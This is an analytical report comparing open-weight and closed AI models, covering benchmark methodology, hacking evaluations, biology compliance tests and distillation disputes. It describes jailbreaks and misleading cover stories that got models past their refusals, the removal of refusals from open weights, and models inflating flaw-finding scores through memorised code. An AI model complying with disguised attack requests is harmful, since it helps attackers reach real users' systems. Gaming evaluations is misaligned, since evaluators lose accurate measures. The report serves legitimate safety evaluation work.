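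Under the 5% rule, noisier data shorten the estimated lag, because a weaker model wins more samples by luck. This is reasonable for someone planning defences, who would rather prepare too early than too late. Anyone claiming that open-weight models have caught up should use the stricter figure.

Epoch's October and May estimates are also hard to compare. The first is an average over nearly three years and the second over five months. The scores have changed too, as Epoch added results and recalculated the index. GPT-5's best score was about six points above that of OpenAI's older o3 in the October data, but less than three points above it in the May data. The change from seven points to eight is too small to show that the score gap grew.

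### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. yaroslavvb's tracker puts it 2.2 months behind. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, using a suite of tests it had committed to before seeing the results. V4 did worst on tests that DeepSeek had left out, including ARC-AGI-2 and a private software test.

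Other developers' choices of benchmarks raise the same problem. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work and that none covered long documents or safety-relevant subjects. Moonshot's results do support the narrower claim that Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding.

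Open models lag almost twice as far behind closed ones on Ihle's private benchmarks as on the public ones. Epoch thinks this may be because open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to do well on public tests. But the private benchmarks also test different things, so tuning may not fully explain the difference.

In CAISI's software evaluations, GPT-5.5 scored 81% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix real problems in code, and 78% on CAISI's private PortBench, in which they rewrite a program in another language. The two tests were therefore about equally hard for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified and 42% on PortBench. It may just be worse at this kind of rewriting, but treating its public score as a measure of general software skill would be risky.

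**Saturated tests.** A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it, so it can't show how far ahead a stronger model is. The three mathematics tests in CAISI's evaluation of V4 were saturated, with GPT-5.5 scoring between 96% and 100% and V4 scoring 96% or 97%. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model nearly matched GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test (89.3% against 89.8%) but scored much lower on one hacking test (40% against 73.5%).

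The remedy is to replace old tests with harder ones, which makes it difficult to compare scores over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore gives each era its own benchmarks and sets the era's best result to 100. On that scale, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and DeepSeek V3 later scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Artificial Analysis replaces the tests inside its index. In July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Kimi K3 scored 57, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Claude Fable 5 60. After a new version of the index came out in September, Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53. The difference between scores from two versions of the index is therefore meaningless.

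*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) criticises CAISI's result for V4 because three benchmarks account for most of the gap. By CAISI's own figures, V4 was between 33 and 39 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and a hacking benchmark, and no more than 7 points behind on the other six. CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 was the only reasoning test and the hacking benchmark was the only hacking test, so each counted for a whole subject. CAISI also ran V4 on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the rest.

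CAISI committed to its test suite in advance, so it didn't pick tests to make V4 look bad, but that doesn't show that the suite represents what people use AI for. Four of the six tests with small differences were nearly saturated, so they would have shown a small difference whatever the real gap in capability. The other two, SWE-Bench Verified and a science test, were about as far from saturated as ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, and V4 was only 7 and 5 points behind on them. This supports the critics' point that the size of the gap depends heavily on a few tests.

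CAISI's two results are also hard to compare because they depend on particular tests. By July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a second hacking test. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on seven of the eight benchmarks used for both models, and slightly below it on PortBench. The narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may therefore be partly due to the change of tests.

**Elicitation** is the effort an evaluator puts into drawing out a model's full capability. A model that does long tasks needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. CAISI used the same simple harness for every model. Brand and Lambert argue that this understates what models can do, because developers train them to work in richer harnesses such as Claude Code. They want evaluators to use the harness and prompts that suit each model best. That could raise closed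 models' scores as well as open ones', so it's unclear whether the gap would grow or shrink. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier in practice than Lambert does.

Small choices in how a model is tested can change its scores a lot. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI doesn't tune its hacking tests for open-weight models, and it warned that its results may slightly understate those models' skills (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, 2026).

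Token budgets limit how much text a model can read and write during a task. CAISI allowed the equivalent of one million tokens per task on two of its benchmarks and 500,000 on another, counting output in full and input at a fraction. A model that needs more steps for the same work will run out sooner. Kimi K3's published scores came from its maximum effort setting, which thezvi says typically used far more tokens than Fable or Sol did in similar tests. A fixed budget shows what a user gets for a given amount of computation, while a very large one comes closer to showing what a patient attacker could get.

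An open-weight model will score lower if its host compresses it too much or configures the software badly. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own rented hardware with the developers' recommended settings. It then repeated a science test for which the developer had already reported results, and checked that the results agreed. A serious hosting error in CAISI's figures is therefore unlikely. Such errors are more likely to affect estimates that collect scores from many evaluators.

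yaroslavvb measures the lag on the day a developer releases an open-weight model, when the lag is shortest. It then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch averages over all days, so its figure includes this growth. Suppose each new open-weight model is three months behind on release and a better one arrives every two months. The lag would climb from three months to five before each new release, so yaroslavvb's method would give three months and Epoch's would give four.

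Published estimates of the lag mostly compare models that outsiders can use. Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the true gap because closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April, and the public had to wait even longer for a comparable model. The date when a model becomes available internally is better for judging which developers are technically ahead, but outsiders rarely know it.

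### What would show that open models have caught up

Nobody has yet run a test that could settle the question, though the components for one exist. Evaluators would need to write down what counts as "matching" before they see any results. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because small tests often miss real differences. If a closed model solves 80 of 100 tasks and an open-weight model solves 70, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the two could be judged equal. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to about 4 points. Evaluators could instead require strong evidence that the open-weight model is, for example, no more than three points worse in each subject. Separate results for each subject would prevent a lead in coding from making up for weakness in mathematics.

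The tasks would have to be new and private. Evaluators can run open-weight models on their own machines without the developer seeing the questions, but questions for a closed model usually pass through its developer's servers, and a later version might learn from them. ARC-AGI-2's test set is called "semi-private" for a related reason, since a few outside parties may have seen it. A fair test would therefore use new tasks in each round or have the closed developers agree to keep no copies. The tasks should also be hard enough that the best closed model fails a substantial share of them.

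Comparisons of open and closed models should include many long tasks. Short questions mostly test knowledge and single steps of reasoning, where open-weight models already do well. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models lagged by four to five months on separate tasks and by about seven months on a long simulated attack, although AISI had fewer long scenarios. A model that is slightly less reliable at each step falls much further behind over many steps. For example, a model that completes each step 99% of the time would finish a task of 50 independent steps about 61% of the time, while a model that completes each step 97% of the time would finish it about 22% of the time.

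Evaluators could give every model equal elicitation without using identical set-ups. They could run each model once in a common harness and once in the best one available for it, after spending the same number of working hours on each model. They could also report results at several token budgets and ask each open-weight developer to confirm that its model was running properly. CAISI has already tested Mythos Preview and other closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so refusals by those safeguards need not hide what a closed model can do. The same arrangement would let evaluators include models that the public can't use yet, and report the gap with and without them.

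The result would also need dates for both announcement and weight release, the second of which matters most for enforcement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. That is a short delay, but @IT cites an analysis by the research firm RedMonk which found that such delays are generally getting longer. Meta took 96 days to release the weights of Llama 3.1 after announcing it. Raschka's 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro runs from 1 September to 3 December. The lag is 52 days if counted to Moonshot's announcement of the model on 23 October, and 64 days if counted to the release of the weights on 4 November.

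Finally, evaluators would have to repeat the test across several releases. A strong open-weight model may come out just before the next closed one, and a test run between the two releases would show near parity. Mozilla's average gap was close to zero in February 2025 and then widened again. Evaluators could reasonably say that open-weight models had matched the frontier if, over about a year, those models met the agreed standard soon after each of several new closed models came out, including at least one that was a large advance.

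## How far behind are they in dangerous capabilities?

In hacking, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. No comparable figure exists for biological weapons, because the US government's tests measured how readily a model answers dangerous questions and didn't check whether the answers were right.

A general score such as the ECI is a poor guide to either danger because it combines many skills, most of them harmless. GLM-5.2, for example, was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. CAISI found that it matched a model six months older (GPT-5.2) in overall ability, but one only four months older (Claude Opus 4.6) in hacking.

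Kimi K3 was weaker in hacking than its general scores suggested. It was about five months behind on the ECI and beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's published benchmarks. But in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored only 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn software flaws into working attacks. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported scores of 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview on the same test.

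Developers can also raise or lower a dangerous skill on purpose. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. Because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, those outputs would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little hacking. The accusation is unproven, but the explanation would apply to any developer that trained on the outputs of a closed model's public version.

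### Short tasks and whole attacks

AISI's July study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

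At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per task. Each open-weight model matched the same closed models as before, so a small token budget doesn't explain the lag.

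The other test was The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview had completed. It is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, starting each with access to the network.

On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

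AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. If planning is the problem, open-weight models could become better attackers through general training on long tasks, even if their developers never train them to hack.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run:

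| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length attempt on the network | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| A short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could buy about 70 attempts by V4-Pro for the price of one by Opus. More attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, so low prices matter most for tasks within the cheaper model's reach.

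AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has therefore shortened, although the 2026 estimate rests on two models. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched also all came out before April 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made a large jump that month, and AISI said its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat it.

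### Kimi K3 and the April jump

Kimi K3 gave a first indication of whether open-weight models could match that jump. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July and found it more capable than GLM-5.2 but far less capable than the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
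| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, a model gets a version of V8 with the flaw, along with the official fix, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark has 16 milestones, from triggering the flaw to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. A model's score is the share of all these milestones it reaches.

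Kimi K3's 32% score therefore came entirely from milestones short of arbitrary code execution, the most dangerous outcome. The score was a little under half that of the best models, but Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while they did so 20 times. With 41 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. UK AISI and CAISI also ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

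On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

The lag depends on which of these milestones one uses. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 just over three months later.

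| Milestone | Closed model | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's level on short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Opus 4.5's average progress through the network | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| One complete attack on the network | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Just over 3 months |
| Complete attacks in most attempts | Mythos Preview, by May 2026 | Kimi K3 fell short | Unknown |

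A single complete attack is the more cautious milestone for defenders, because attackers can try again. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker has about an even chance of completing at least one attack in seven attempts, and a 90% chance in 22. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. In a real network, failed attempts might also alert defenders.

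### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back its weights for two weeks of more safety work. It published its own test scores alongside figures for Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. The journalists Baptista and Chen noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
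| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| The same in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws and clearly behind at turning them into attacks. The timed test has 869 tasks, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, so in six hours GLM-5.3 completed 15% of them and Mythos 5 completed 28%. Having six hours instead of two let GLM-5.3 complete 25 more tasks and Mythos 5, a closed model, complete 66 more. This fits AISI's finding that open-weight models were further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

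The equal scores at finding flaws may partly reflect memory. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, which had probably seen much of that code in training, to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes it gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so memory inflates the scores of both kinds of model and makes it hard to tell which are ahead.

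ExploitBench has a different weakness, which is that a model can reach a milestone through a flaw other than the one the task is about. According to noze, the share of milestones reached through the intended flaw ranged from 36.4% to 83.1%, depending on the model. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but this means the score measures a model's ability to find any way in and doesn't show how well it can exploit a particular flaw.

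GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% was more than double the 24% that UK AISI and CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie said the gains came from further training on the same 743-billion-parameter base, KrASIA reports. An open-weight developer can therefore catch up considerably in one dangerous skill within weeks, and a forecast based on the average lag would miss it.

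Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 itself. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be chance. On Anthropic's private test of a similar skill, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both failed.

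Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. But its result agrees with Z.ai's own figure, since CAISI had put Mythos Preview at 57%. By this measure, an open-weight model matched the first of the April models after about four months. The best closed models had improved by then. In July they achieved arbitrary code execution on about half the ExploitBench tasks, whereas GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of its attempts, although the two sets of tests may have used different settings.

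Irregular's simulated attacks also showed a large gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in August, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete one. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12, though their assessments weren't identical to GLM-5.3's.

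On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier, using a version of the ECI that measures hacking ability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, estimated a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Part of the difference may come from the date each lag is counted from, because a lag counted back from October is two months longer than one counted back from the model's release in August.

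Epoch's figure is also longer than the four-month overall lag it estimated in May, so by its measures open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. With only a few leading open-weight models to compare, one developer's choice to train for hacking can change which lag is longer.

These results all predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November. It did far better than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own test of finding flaws, even after the filtering.

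### Attacks on real browsers

Later in October, Epoch tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks before users received the fixes. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix some time before it reaches users. The model succeeded on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, and Epoch put the cost at roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop and could read files on a victim's computer if the victim opened a web page.

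Six successes out of six is weaker evidence than it looks, because every attack relied on the same previously unpublished flaw. The model found the flaw again each time, but it might have failed on all six releases if the flaw hadn't existed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome and failed, though they warned that a better model might succeed.

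The study still addresses part of the complaint that hacking tests are artificial, since the target was a browser that millions of people use. It also shows that a model several months behind the frontier can be dangerous. Firefox users are at risk if the model can break the current version before the fix arrives, even if a stronger closed model exists.

A closed model had shown a similar ability earlier. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Epoch counted successes per release, which could contain several fixes, while Anthropic counted them per fix, so the results don't show that GLM-5.3 was better.

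Smaller models can do some of this work too. In another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, built an attack from a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. According to Kumari, the attack took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. Both flaws were already public, which made the task much easier than the one GLM-5.3 failed in Epoch's Chrome test.

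### How the test conditions affect the gap

AISI's simulated networks have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and they contain a deliberately planted attack route. All models therefore look more dangerous than they would against a well-run company. The effect on the lag is less obvious, but harder networks seem to widen the gaps between models. For example, GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network in AISI's December test, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network every time. GLM-5.3 would probably have failed too, since it trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own results.

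AISI didn't tune its tests for open-weight models, so its results may understate what those models can do. A serious attacker could spend weeks adapting a downloaded model to one kind of target. CAISI also tested the models only with their own refusals in place. GLM-5.2 never refused the exploit-development tasks, so refusals probably had little effect on its results there, but they may have lowered some other scores for both open and closed models.

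CAISI tested closed models with their system-level safeguards off. This is the right choice for estimating how long defenders have before open-weight models can do what closed ones can do now. But the results include abilities that the public can't use, because the closed models on sale have those safeguards on.

Someone without special access may therefore already get the most help with hacking from an open-weight model, even if some closed models score much higher. This applies to defenders as well. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping.

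### Biology: willingness to answer and ability to help

A model is dangerous only if it is both willing and able to help, and the two need separate tests. Evaluators have measured both for hacking. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them. It kept refusing when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building attacks without any stated bad intention.

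GLM-5.3 behaved similarly. It refused openly malicious requests in Anthropic's tests, but Realtid reports that it complied 64% of the time when the request came with a misleading cover story. Both models seem to respond more to a request's stated purpose than to the work involved. Their hacking ability is also easy to check, because a computer can confirm whether an attack worked.

CAISI used a private set of sensitive biology questions to test how readily GLM-5.2 would answer them. The model answered more of them than the American models, and in more relevant detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The American models had their system-level safeguards on for this comparison, while GLM-5.2 had only its own refusals, as it would on a private machine.

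These results are very weak evidence about ability. CAISI states that the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". A model that gave a long, confident, useless answer would look more dangerous than one that could answer correctly but refused. Part of the difference between GLM-5.2 and the American models also comes from the classifiers around the American models, which are separate from the models' own abilities.

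Whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests matters less than what it can do, because people who have the weights can train the refusals away. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model. Once the refusals are gone, the danger depends on what the model knows and how well it can guide someone through practical work, which is the part with the least public evidence.

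The nearest evidence in CAISI's report comes from general science tests, which show that GLM-5.2 was not far behind three leading American models in scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and the American models scored between 91% and 96%. On FrontierScience, which CAISI used to test harder scientific reasoning, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and the American models scored between 79% and 83%.

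These scores are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Neither score separates biology from the other sciences, and answering an exam question is different from working out why an experiment failed. Two models with the same science score could also know very different amounts about pathogens if one developer had filtered that material out of its training data. GLM-5.2's scores make it unlikely that a general lack of scientific knowledge would stop it from helping, but they don't show that it could help.

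A better test would remove the model's refusals, then have specialists grade its answers for accuracy and practical use. It would also test closed models with their classifiers turned off, so that evaluators could compare the models' capabilities. Even then, a correct answer might not help someone with no laboratory experience, and evaluators would need trials with people to find out.

Anthropic has tested models in some other military fields, using simulated tasks in intelligence and conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that open-weight models typically scored between Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos-class models, and that their abilities were often still concerning. That range is wide and can't be converted into a lag in months.

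## What lets open models keep up, and could the gap widen?

Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have far less compute (processing power for training, testing and running models) than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *China's AI runs on American chips*, a December 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, puts America's total AI compute at about 16 times China's. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by the law and policy journal Just Security, puts the ratio nearer 5 to 1. Even a fivefold gap is a large disadvantage for developers that trail by only a few months, so something other than compute must make up much of the difference.

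### Cheaper training and shared knowledge

A developer that trains later needs less compute to reach the same capability, because algorithms and data keep improving. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* estimates that the compute needed falls about six-fold each year. Suppose the leader has G times as much compute as a follower, and the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year. If the follower's compute stays constant, it can match the leader's present model after

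T = ln G / ln r years

With G = 10 and r = 6, the wait is about 15 months. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for an r of up to 60, which would cut the wait to about seven months. Both estimates leave out some of the compute needed for reasoning models, which use more each time they are run because they work through a problem at length before answering.

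Developers learn about these improvements from papers, from published models and sometimes just from hearing that a rival has made something work. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Within seven months, a small academic team with little public information had built a model that scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, probably using about half the compute. Several developers also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

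SemiAnalysis describes a repeating cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and others work out how to reproduce it. On its chosen tests, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and five to six months to match the first reliable agents.

Shared research also helps the leaders, since OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's papers. Epoch AI therefore doubts that shared research makes up for a ten-fold compute disadvantage. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would perhaps need three months to train a new model. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research.

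Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs or countries. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and turned down a job at Apple, according to Antena 3 CNN. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work.

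Researchers also move from China to the United States, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices. Nobody seems to have measured how many months these moves add to the lag or remove from it.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In the original, stricter sense, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, which carries less information but is still useful.

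NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a report on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

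The strong model can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts at them. Developers everywhere use distillation, often to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

### What the laboratories allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

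In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that had lasted about six weeks (Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

The last column below converts these claims into a rough volume of text, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. The researcher Nathan Lambert suggested that length, and Epoch AI used it for its own estimate.

| Developer | Date of allegation | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
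|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million | 288 billion |

DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil its own R1 model into smaller ones, so the alleged collections by Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba were large enough to matter. DeepSeek's alleged collection was small, but that figure includes only data taken from Claude that Anthropic detected.

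The US government later made accusations too. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the core of their strategy.

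Some of the agencies' details should be read with care. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1, so it could only have helped with later versions of V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI offers for download. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

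### What the accused developers reply

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded to the February allegation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in June. Moonshot later denied the accusations about Kimi K3, according to Antena 3. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

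Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, his count of the time between the public releases of Fable 5 and Kimi K3. scaling01 counts 37 days between the same releases. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

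Either period is too short to train such a large model from scratch, so Fable 5 can't have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities. But Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, which needs far less data. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so a lab can start collecting answers almost immediately. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models.

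Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of answers, The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports. This fits the allegation but doesn't prove it, because a model can also pick up the name from the large amount of Claude-written text on the public internet.

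Both sides have interests in this dispute. A Fudan University memo (2026) notes that Anthropic used its allegation to argue for American controls on chip exports. Moonshot risks American sanctions if the government's claims prove true.

### How much distillation helps

An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

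In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves and found patchy evidence. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the savings in pre-training compute were several-fold on a graduate-level science test (GPQA Diamond) and more than a hundred-fold on a mathematics test. The savings vary so much between tests that they are weak evidence about general ability. In a broader comparison, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size across several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so six-fold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

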